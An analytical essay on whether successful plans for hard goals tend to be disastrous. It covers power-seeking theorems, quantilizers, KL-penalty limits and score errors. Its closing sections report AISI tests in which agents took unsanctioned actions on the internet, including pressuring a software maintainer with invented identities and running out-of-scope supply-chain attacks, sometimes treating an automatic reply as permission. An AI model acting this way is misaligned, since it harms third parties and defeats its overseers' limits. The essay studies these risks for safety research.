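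Even without these limits, the theorems wouldn't establish the plan-space argument, because they count goals, while the argument counts the plans that achieve one fixed goal. Each row of the table is a different goal. Suppose the goal is to do task C. Only one plan in the tree achieves it, and that plan begins by staying on. Now suppose there are two ways to reach C, one across an empty field and one through somebody's house. The plan-space argument requires most successful routes to be like the one through the house. The swapping proof can't show this, because it exchanges rewards between final states and both routes end in the same state.

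The theorems support the narrower idea that an action can be useful for many goals even if nobody programmed in a desire for power. This helps explain instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show how many of the ways to reach one particular goal involve hurting people.

### What the critics and defenders establish

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to examine how much follows from the fact that power would be useful, assuming that an AI's desires are random. He remarks that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia, the superintelligent AI in his examples, only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just keep them waiting.

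Gallow proved that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options in a single decision. But he also found that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to preserve her desires, and to make choices that lead to further choices. The last tendency resembles the result for the small tree. Suppose Sia can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of nine others tomorrow. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so with random desires she will wait nine times out of ten.

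However, having more choices doesn't always make an agent safer. In another of his examples, Sia can choose to stay alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so random desires usually favour it. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he found support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He also points out that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely pick either.

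*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction between what would help a goal and what an agent will do. Agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Predicting catastrophe would require showing that AI systems care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a country seeking power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

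These objections are weaker against the lottery than against a prediction about agents. The lottery draws plans at random and keeps any that achieve the one specified result, whatever their other effects, so there are no competing goals to weigh. Bensinger can therefore go from "this step helps" to "successful plans often contain this step" without describing anyone's motives. But the objections regain their force when he applies the result to AI, because if an AI system has several goals, or cares a little about people, its plans won't resemble random plans selected only for success.

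Two other papers question parts of instrumental convergence that matter less here. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bensinger's argument relies on resources and threats, so it could hold without goal preservation. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The lottery uses a simple one, in which a step promotes the goal if it makes success more likely.

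*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. A forum critic of Turner's work explained one way such theorems can prove too little. If power means the ability to achieve one's goals, it is easy to show that agents will tend to want it, but hard to show that power in this sense would mean disempowering humanity. For example, being able to finish a jigsaw is power in this sense, but it threatens nobody.

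The argument can be defended against some of the criticism. Jannes Elstner, a forum commenter, accepted that Turner's theorems are about selecting from a collection of agents and don't show that a particular trained agent will seek power. He thought that later work by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna applied more directly to particular agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. He warned that the claim may not predict much, because one can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a ship gives more power to someone who wants to cross the sea than to someone who wants to farm.

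Tarsney made an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, for whom instrumental convergence predicts more. An agent that could control almost everything has less need to choose between the ship and the farm, because it could have both. Some decisive plans would give that much power to whoever carried them out, including many plans for owning the only fast emulations. But an inspection treaty that kept everyone from building dangerous AI would permanently change what people can do while leaving power spread among many governments, so the argument from near-absolute power would be much weaker against it.

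## How selecting for success changes the risk

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, all we know about the randomly drawn plan is that it would succeed. Bensinger's claim is therefore about the probability that a plan is disastrous given that it works. We can split this probability into two parts, one that depends mainly on the search and one that depends mainly on the goal.

### Prior odds and the success ratio

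Let D stand for "the plan is disastrous" and S for "the plan succeeds". Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of one fifth is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives

P(D given S) / P(not D given S) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(S given D) / P(S given not D)]

The rule holds because P(D given S) equals P(D) × P(S given D) / P(S), and the same is true with "not D" in place of D. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(S).

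The *prior odds*, P(D) / P(not D), are the odds that a plan from the source is disastrous, before anyone selects for success. The *success ratio*, P(S given D) / P(S given not D), is the rate at which disastrous plans succeed divided by the rate at which other plans do.

Suppose a source contains a trillion plans, a million of them disastrous. The prior odds of disaster are then about one in a million. The table shows the effect of selecting from these plans for each of two goals.

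| | Easier goal | Harder goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous plans that succeed | 1 in 10, or 100,000 | 1 in 10, or 100,000 |
| Other plans that succeed | 1 in 10,000, or 100 million | 1 in a billion, or 1,000 |
| Success ratio | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Odds that a successful plan is disastrous | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 |

Both columns have the same source and the same number of disastrous plans that succeed. A successful plan for the harder goal is almost certainly disastrous because nearly all the plans that aren't disastrous have failed. Bensinger expects this pattern, and his premises about gathering resources and removing threats are reasons to think that the success ratio is large when the goal is hard.

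A better source of plans can offset a large success ratio. If the prior odds for the harder goal were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the odds after selection would be 1 to 10,000. Bensinger accepts this in principle. He writes that a safe AI would have to draw from a much narrower space of plans that are still powerful enough to save the world but far less dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

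The search and the goal can't be fully separated, because the success ratio also depends on which harmless plans are in the source. Adding 999 pages of gibberish for every real plan makes the source look much safer but doesn't change the odds of disaster after selection. Disastrous plans become a thousand times rarer, but gibberish never succeeds, so the success rate among harmless plans also falls by a factor of a thousand and the success ratio rises to match. To lower the odds, a developer has to add harmless plans that work or remove disastrous ones, and neither is possible if the goal can't be reached without a disaster.

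All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the success ratio for a decisive plan.

### A limit that doesn't require the success ratio

Someone who knows only how often the source produces disasters and successes can still put an upper limit on the risk. By definition, P(D given S) equals P(D and S) / P(S). A plan can't be both disastrous and successful more often than it is disastrous, so

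P(D given S) ≤ P(D) / P(S)

With a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in the source, the limit depends on how rare success is.

| Plans in the source that succeed | Highest possible risk after selection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 |

The last two rows give no information, since every probability is at most 1. The limit becomes useless once success is as rare as disaster. In the earlier example, the limit is about 1 in 100 for the easier goal, where the true risk is about 1 in 1,000, and about 10 for the harder goal.

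Disaster can be unlikely even when the limit is useless. If all the disastrous plans in the source failed, selecting for success would remove every one of them, however rare success was. But we would have to know something about the disastrous plans to establish this, and the limit is attractive because it works without such knowledge.

### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, built an AI design around the same inequality and presented it at a workshop in 2016. Her *quantilizer* ranks the plans in a trusted source by score and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. The source might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

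MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the purpose of a quantilizer with an AI tasked with reducing cancer rates. The AI could do so by giving people some other fatal illness. A system that looks for the highest score might choose this plan, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to, because people would hardly ever do it and it would therefore make up very little of the source the quantilizer samples from.

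The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let *p(a)* be the probability of plan *a* in the source, *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and *h(a)* the harm it would do, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up what remains to fill the gap, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

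Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the source

With *q* at 10%, the expected harm is at most 10 times the source's, and with *q* at 1% it is at most 100 times. This guarantee holds regardless of which plans are harmful or whether they tend to score well. If *h* is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and the top fraction is exactly the plans that succeed, the guarantee is the same as the limit P(D) / P(S).

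Picking the highest-scoring plan has no such guarantee. Suppose a source contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them would poison 1,000 people while the rest are harmless. The source's expected harm is one poisoning. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans has at most a 1% chance of choosing the bad one, so it causes at most 10 poisonings on average. If the bad plan scores highest, picking the highest-scoring plan causes 1,000. With a million plans and one that poisons a million people, the source's average is still one and the quantilizer's is still at most 10, but the highest-scoring plan could now poison a million.

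Mixing the two approaches doesn't necessarily help. A designer might subtract a penalty for unusual plans from each plan's score and then take the highest total. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, points out that such a system still tends to settle on one plan, and all the hidden harm could be in that plan. The post also reports Taylor's result that if no plan may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, no method achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing.

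Quantilizing also answers an older objection to AI systems that aim only for "good enough". The objection is that such a system might build a second AI that aims for the maximum, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will rarely do this if handing over to such an AI is very unlikely under the source. This matters for decisive plans because a typical short winning plan might be to build a powerful AI and obey it, as a critic of Bensinger's lottery noted.

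### What the quantilizer gives up

The factor 1/*q* limits benefits as well as harm. If one plan in ten million would succeed, a quantilizer with *q* at one in a thousand has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that works. To make success likely, *q* has to be about as small as the share of successful plans. The guarantee on harm is then useful only if the source produces successful plans much more often than disastrous ones. Existing human plans may meet that condition for building a bridge, but it is much harder to be confident that they meet it for a goal no human plan has come close to achieving.

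A smaller *q* also takes more computation. The obvious way to quantilize is to draw many plans, score them all and pick from the top, which takes about 1/*q* draws for each plan kept. A search that finds rare plans without drawing all the others would be much faster, but its designers would have to show that it still picks fairly from the source.

The guarantee covers one choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 10% can make an action up to ten times as likely, so ten such choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI also lists situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results as a problem for quantilizers.

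Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if the unscored effects can be very bad but can't be very good. Suppose instead that half the source's plans have unscored effects worth +100 and the other half −100, so that they average zero. If the harmful half scores better, choosing from the top half loses 100 every time. With effects of +1,000 and −1,000, the source still averages zero but the loss grows to 1,000, and larger effects can increase it without limit. When unscored effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only copying the source unchanged has a guarantee.

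A decisive plan could easily have large effects, good or bad, that the score doesn't measure. *when to use quantilization* suggests that the assumption might hold for some narrower tasks, if people include everything important in either the score or the demonstrations. The post leaves open whether any pivotal task would qualify.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple computer tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to drive out of a valley but scored points for moving right, and the system that maximised its score drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks by the designer's real measure. On a task with a hopping robot, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human attempts also did clearly better than plain copying of all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers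 did somewhat worse than plain copying. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand human attempts, so they only approximated the ideal one that the proof covers.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers of language models use a looser version of the same idea. They start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely. To keep the trained model from moving too far from the base model, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response, measured in nats. If the trained model always gives a response that the base model would give once in 22,026 tries, the divergence is 10 nats, because *e*¹⁰ is about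 22,026.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of this kind of training. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power of (reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a response with the top reward, relative to one with no reward, by 22,026. The base model still matters, because a response it would never give keeps a probability of zero.

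A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's limit because it restricts an average instead of each plan separately. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance in the source, a quantilizer that uses 10 nats of selection picks from the top 1/22,026, so it can raise that chance to at most about 2%. A system limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats can use all 10 to make the disaster more likely, which raises its chance to about 75%.

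### A source that only imitates people

The base model isn't a person, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can defeat the purpose of staying close to it. In the simplest case, suppose a trusted guard never opens a safe, but an imitation of him opens it once in 1,000 nights because of its uncertainty about what he would do. A new system that also opens the safe once in 1,000 nights has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the guard, because he never opens it.

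Their main theorem is about situations that have never occurred. Suppose the imitation has watched the guard for years without a power cut. One hypothesis is that he always leaves the safe alone. Another is that he leaves it alone until the first power cut and then opens it. Both fit the past perfectly. A careful reasoner gives the second less weight because it takes longer to state, but can't rule it out. If it takes 20 more binary digits, its weight is lower by a factor of about a million. A system that earns reward for opening the safe can wait for a power cut and then act on the second hypothesis, incurring a penalty of about 14 nats.

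More years of watching don't help, because neither hypothesis has made a wrong prediction. As the simplest unprecedented events happen, the system only has to wait for a slightly more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even enormous datasets don't contain.

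The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that no real computer can run, one that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. It shows that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward exists within a modest KL budget, but not that training would find it. Concluding that this behaviour is dangerous also requires assuming that the reward is flawed enough for near-maximal reward to be bad.

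To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. It received a higher reward when a simulated student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With 10 nats, it had moderate success with the same strategy.

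Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was within budget when measured against the model but over budget when measured against people. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat one in about 89% of cases. The experiment involved only a handful of training runs and a harmless kind of failure. Silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's assumption that the highest-reward behaviour tends to be simple.

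The prior odds in the odds formula have to come from the source the planner actually uses. People might never write a certain disastrous plan, yet an imitation of them might give it a one-in-a-billion chance. That chance would be negligible without selection, but selecting for a hard goal could make it matter. A quantilizer that uses an imitation as its source has the same problem.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitation as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If one plausible model gives the guard zero probability of opening the safe, the imitation does too. When the models differ too much for the system to act, it asks a person for help. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, staying close to this imitation also means staying close to the person. But nobody knows how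 to compute it at a practical scale, and it would probably prevent some useful superhuman ability as well as the dangerous kind. The guarantee also covers only actions that the person would never attempt.

### Errors in the score

The calculations so far have assumed that the planner can tell which plans succeed. In practice, it selects plans with a high score, and the score may be wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat each score as the sum of a plan's true value and an error, and find that the result of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are.

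Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error bigger than *t* is 1/*t*², so that an error above a million occurs once in a trillion plans. Training could raise that chance to one in 100,000. The average score would then rise by at least 10, because one in 100,000 plans would score a million or more. But the KL divergence from the base model would be less than 0.0002 nats, since the system would behave as before nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence, and that it can do this without having a higher true value than the base model.

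They also proved a version for selection without a KL penalty, in which someone sets a threshold and picks at random from the plans that score above it. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and very valuable plans are much rarer than very large errors, raising the threshold eventually does no good. The plans that pass do so because of their errors, and their average true value is the same as that of unselected plans.

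This failure is different from the one in the lottery. Under the theorem, the chosen plans will be no better than the source, but if the source is safe on average, they will be too. The danger comes when harm itself produces the high scores, as it would if a plan could earn an enormous score by taking control of the scoring system.

The opposite happens when errors are sufficiently light-tailed and independent of true value. If there is no upper limit on how valuable a plan can be, the average true value of the selected plans then grows without limit as the threshold rises. This can fail if the errors depend on true value. Suppose a scorer judges excellent and terrible plans perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores can then go to mediocre plans that it overrated, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

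Kwa and colleagues tested two models that developers use to score text. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and when the researchers deliberately searched for text with extreme scores, they found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward for little divergence. They couldn't search all possible text, and they think that real errors probably aren't independent of value. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the score, but if a share-trading program's losses all count the same above a certain size, the program has no incentive to avoid the ruinous ones.

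### Seven bits or thirty-three

Arnold's dialogue with Wentworth says that good plans for a hard goal are very rare, and a commenter asked why the exact rarity matters. Selection strength can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If 1% of plans are good, finding one takes about 7 bits, because 2⁷ is 128. If only one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33 bits. The commenter saw no "clear qualitative difference" between the two, and would have been surprised if a method that could reach 50 bits hit a fundamental obstacle after that.

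Another participant replied that it depends on how people recognise a good plan. If a reviewer has to think about each plan's consequences for ten hours, reviewing 100 plans takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The participant correctly calculated that 100 million plans would take about 100,000 years. Ten billion plans would take about 11 million years, even if the reviewer never slept.

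The first commenter answered that reviewers don't have to wait for a perfect plan. In an earlier experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like one. The robot improved long before it managed a successful flip. If each round of comparisons could double the share of good plans, 33 rounds would raise that share from one in ten billion to more than four in five.

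Using comparisons to guide a search works when a nearly good plan looks better than a bad one. A clumsy backflip, for example, looks closer to a backflip than a fall does. But a plan for fast emulation that contains one fatal step may look better than a safe plan with several obvious flaws, and comparisons would then move the search towards the fatal plan.

The reviewers' mistakes also matter more when good plans are rare. Suppose they approve every good plan but also let through one bad plan in 1,000. If 1% of plans are good, then out of 100,000 plans they will approve 1,000 good ones and 99 bad ones, so about 9% of the approved plans are bad. If only one plan in ten billion is good, they will approve about ten million bad plans for each good one. To make an approved plan more likely good than bad, they would have to let through fewer than one bad plan in ten billion.

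## Whether AI systems draw their plans from a human-like source

A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* disputed Bensinger's claim that successful plans for very hard goals are nearly always deadly. The commenter argued that people have carried out many ambitious plans and humanity has survived all of them. The main example was the atomic bomb. Its makers set out to build the most destructive weapon in history but still checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone.

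### The atmosphere calculation

The fear was that the bomb's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the energy released would fuse nuclei in the air around them. Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which he recalled that physicists had ruled this out before the first test in July 1945.

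Los Alamos physicists wrote up the argument in 1946. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy from fusing nitrogen and loses it mainly through radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. The physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. They deliberately assumed dangerous values for unknown quantities, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin narrowed at very high temperatures, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. A 1979 calculation ruled out a runaway reaction in both the air and the oceans.

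The physicists would have died along with everyone else, so they had a strong reason to look for this danger. But they could only check for dangers they had thought of. Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the sea, and he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen so far beyond experience. The check also did not protect the people the planners meant to kill, and the bombs destroyed two cities as intended. Human planners seem to be much better at rejecting plans that would kill them than plans that would kill other people.

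Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose thirty decisive plans in history each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have survived only about 4% of the time, so a risk that high seems unlikely. With a 2% risk per plan, humanity would have survived about 55% of the time, and 2% is still an alarming risk to take repeatedly. And if any of the plans had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back, so anyone who examines the record will find that humanity survived.

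### What Bensinger's answer concedes

Bensinger had already answered this kind of objection in a footnote. He wrote that people are optimistic about plans because the plans they see are weak, because human brains produced them, or both. He added that machine learning systems lack the psychology that humans share and won't stay weak forever.

If past human plans were safe only because they were weak, their safety is not evidence against the plan-space argument. In that case, people haven't yet succeeded at anything hard enough to be dangerous, and a sufficiently strong human plan would be as deadly as any other. But if the plans were safer because human minds produced them, two plans for the same hard goal can carry different risks depending on who or what wrote them.

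Bensinger needs the claim about human minds because his premise about AI contrasts randomly drawn plans with the plans of a civilisation of von Neumanns, who would be much stronger planners than any existing group of people. If a planner's strength alone made its plans deadly, the von Neumanns' plans would be deadly too, and the contrast would be pointless. He therefore accepts that the source of a decisive plan affects how likely it is to be disastrous, even if most of the plans that would work are deadly. His case against AI depends on the narrower claim that AI, as developers now build it, lacks whatever makes human planners safer.

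People disagree about what that is. The commenter who mentioned the bomb credited much of it to the reviews and checks that surround science. They expected a mixed group of people and slightly superhuman AIs to be about as safe as human science if it kept those checks. They thought a single machine that planned and carried out research at the push of a button could be dangerous, but only because its makers had removed everything that makes science safe. Bensinger credits complicated machinery in the human brain, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by growing up like a child. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or invent a substitute.

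Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thought that human plans were evidence against Bensinger's view. Evolution searched for brains, and brains search for plans, so human plans come from one search process that another built. Bensinger expects AI systems with this structure to produce plans that resemble random draws, but human plans don't resemble random draws. Another commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argued similarly that if humans were reliably ambitious and power-seeking, that would be evidence that superintelligent AI will be too, so the fact that they aren't must be at least weak evidence that it won't. Someone else answered that of course humans don't look random to other humans. Human plans have been much less safe for other species than for people.

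### Whether training resembles drawing short texts

A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values. Training changes these values in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Many different settings fit the examples equally well, in the same way that many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6. A training method tends to arrive at some of these settings more than others, and this tendency is called its *inductive bias*. The bias affects what the network does in situations that the examples don't cover, including any attempt to plan for a goal that nobody has reached.

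Pope called Bensinger's intuition about this process "wildly wrong". He said gradient descent does nothing like picking at random from all the settings that fit the examples, and he cited a paper in support. One commenter replied that the paper showed only that the random pick favours different settings from the ones people had assumed. Another said experiments had found that repeatedly giving a network random values until one set fits produces much the same inductive bias as gradient descent.

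Pope answered that any learning process, including a child's, can count as a random draw in which some results are more likely than others, so calling training a random draw is uninformative until someone specifies which results are more likely. In Bensinger's random draw, the more likely results are texts that are short in some formal language. Pope asked why this should describe gradient descent at all, let alone better than it describes human learning.

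Another commenter doubted that favouring short plans would favour deadly ones, because steps for taking over the world make a plan longer. An AI might still choose the longer plan if it were trying to maximise its chance of success. But it could instead consider plans as they came up and take the first that seemed good enough. Whether that plan was dangerous would depend on which plans came up first, which the commenter considered an empirical question.

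### Whether any large difference is enough

A commenter, apparently dxu, questioned the need to know exactly how AI systems differ from people, arguing that if their inductive biases differ at all, they are unlikely to produce the same kinds of plans as we do. Pope replied that inductive biases also vary between people, who aren't all deadly enemies. As an example, he said that people whose brain hemispheres are no longer connected don't acquire alien values. He also argued that training on human writing gives networks human-like habits, at least to some extent.

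A commenter suggested a more careful version of Bensinger's argument. In this version, human plans have features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks will lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ. The commenter acknowledged that the human training data offered some hope, but thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expected things to go well, because the AIs would be stranger than literal aliens.

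A planner that differs more from people isn't necessarily more dangerous. A route-finding program is less like a person than a chimpanzee is, but most drivers would consider the program safer to have in the car. The argument from difference works only if human plans are a small, safe group surrounded by deadly ones. The evidence for that is the lottery, and its result depends on how it weights plans.

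The most optimistic commenter went further than Pope and called language models "extremely human, not alien at all", arguing that a model trained on human writing is a distillation of human thought and that its internal representations resemble those in the brain's language areas. A critic replied that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same data, with the same aim of predicting what comes next, and still work nothing like a brain. Bensinger had made a similar point, that a system can predict people without being like them, just as it can model clouds well without being a cloud. He expected most systems that imitate people successfully to be complex and alien inside, but he wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever become capable enough to invent whole-brain emulation.

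The optimist conceded that knowing the same things as people doesn't make an AI share their goals. Two agents with identical models of the world could want different things and end up killing each other. But the optimist hoped that because human writing also contains people's plans and value judgements, developers could influence a model's goals by choosing its training text.

Another commenter suggested asking a model how a person would achieve a goal and then following that plan. This draws from a different set of plans than asking the model to achieve the goal itself. But no person has invented fast whole-brain emulation, so the model would have to guess how a person would do it. An imitation can be accurate about everything it has observed and still go wrong in a situation that has never occurred, as the guard in Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows.

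Even a model that nearly always plans like a person might not be safe on a hard goal. If a tiny share of its candidate plans are strange and disastrous, they could make up most of the plans that succeed, because a hard goal can rule out nearly all the others. A model's good behaviour on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that its decisive plans are safe.

### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

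Joe Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe even if its motives are quite unlike a person's. He argued this in a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but wrote the response in a personal capacity.

The book argues that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives. These drives produce good behaviour during training but lead to catastrophe once the AI becomes powerful or faces unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem for an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. Such an AI's goals would have to be exactly right, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to the extreme could leave a world with almost nothing that humans value.

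But Carlsmith doesn't think developers should build that kind of AI. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its safety would then depend mainly on its attitude to actions, and it could be safe even if it refused dangerous ones for reasons no human would share. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can make mistakes a person never would and still be reliable enough for everyday use, even on unfamiliar images.

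Mislabelling one cat does no harm, so the comparison is less reassuring for an AI with many chances to do serious damage. If an AI has 10,000 independent opportunities to go rogue and a 99.99% chance of rejecting each one, the chance that it takes at least one is about 63%. Limiting these opportunities lowers the risk. Carlsmith requires safe behaviour only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, but a long decisive plan would probably involve many such situations.

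Carlsmith also points out that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy its principles don't forbid. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, could still mislead a minister with carefully chosen true statements. A stronger search makes this worse because it is better at finding gaps in the rules, and strange motives make those gaps harder to predict. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than humans and have strange drives.

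Carlsmith finds evidence on both sides about how human-like current systems are. The systems learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, so later training can aim at those concepts directly. Evolution couldn't do this with humans, because they had no concept of genetic fitness for it to aim at. Fairly simple training has also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations, and he complains that pessimists learn from failures but not from successes. But he also finds some models' written reasoning creepy and thinks their motives may turn out to be very strange.

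AI systems have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but Carlsmith notes that they mostly did so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal.

### Agents that went beyond their task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes an example of such task-driven behaviour in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI had AI agents try to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks, running seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

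| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

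The 19 actions weren't independent. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. We therefore can't infer from the table how often Mythos 5 would take such actions if it started afresh each time.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that they did it to complete the task, which supports Bensinger's view that a plan can include hostile steps without a hostile motive. But the methods were human ones. Fraudsters also invent identities to gain people's trust, and human writing contains many descriptions of how they do it. Pope's point about human data makes it more likely that AI plans will resemble human plans, but they may resemble the plans of people we wouldn't trust.

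A hard task can also favour the fraudster's plan over an honest one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. If honest methods appear certain to fail, selecting for success leaves only dishonest ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

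AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for attacks. The results therefore can't show how often the public versions of the models would do this. The missing classifiers matter less for learning what plans the models produce, because a classifier can block a plan without changing the model's tendency to propose it.

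### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a test it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. This time the internet was simulated too, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

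Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified some attacks by saying that they weren't dangerous or that nothing prohibited them. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about the nearest strategy that an AI's principles don't forbid. Astra sometimes interpreted the limits on its task in ways that let it go ahead, rather than simply ignoring them.

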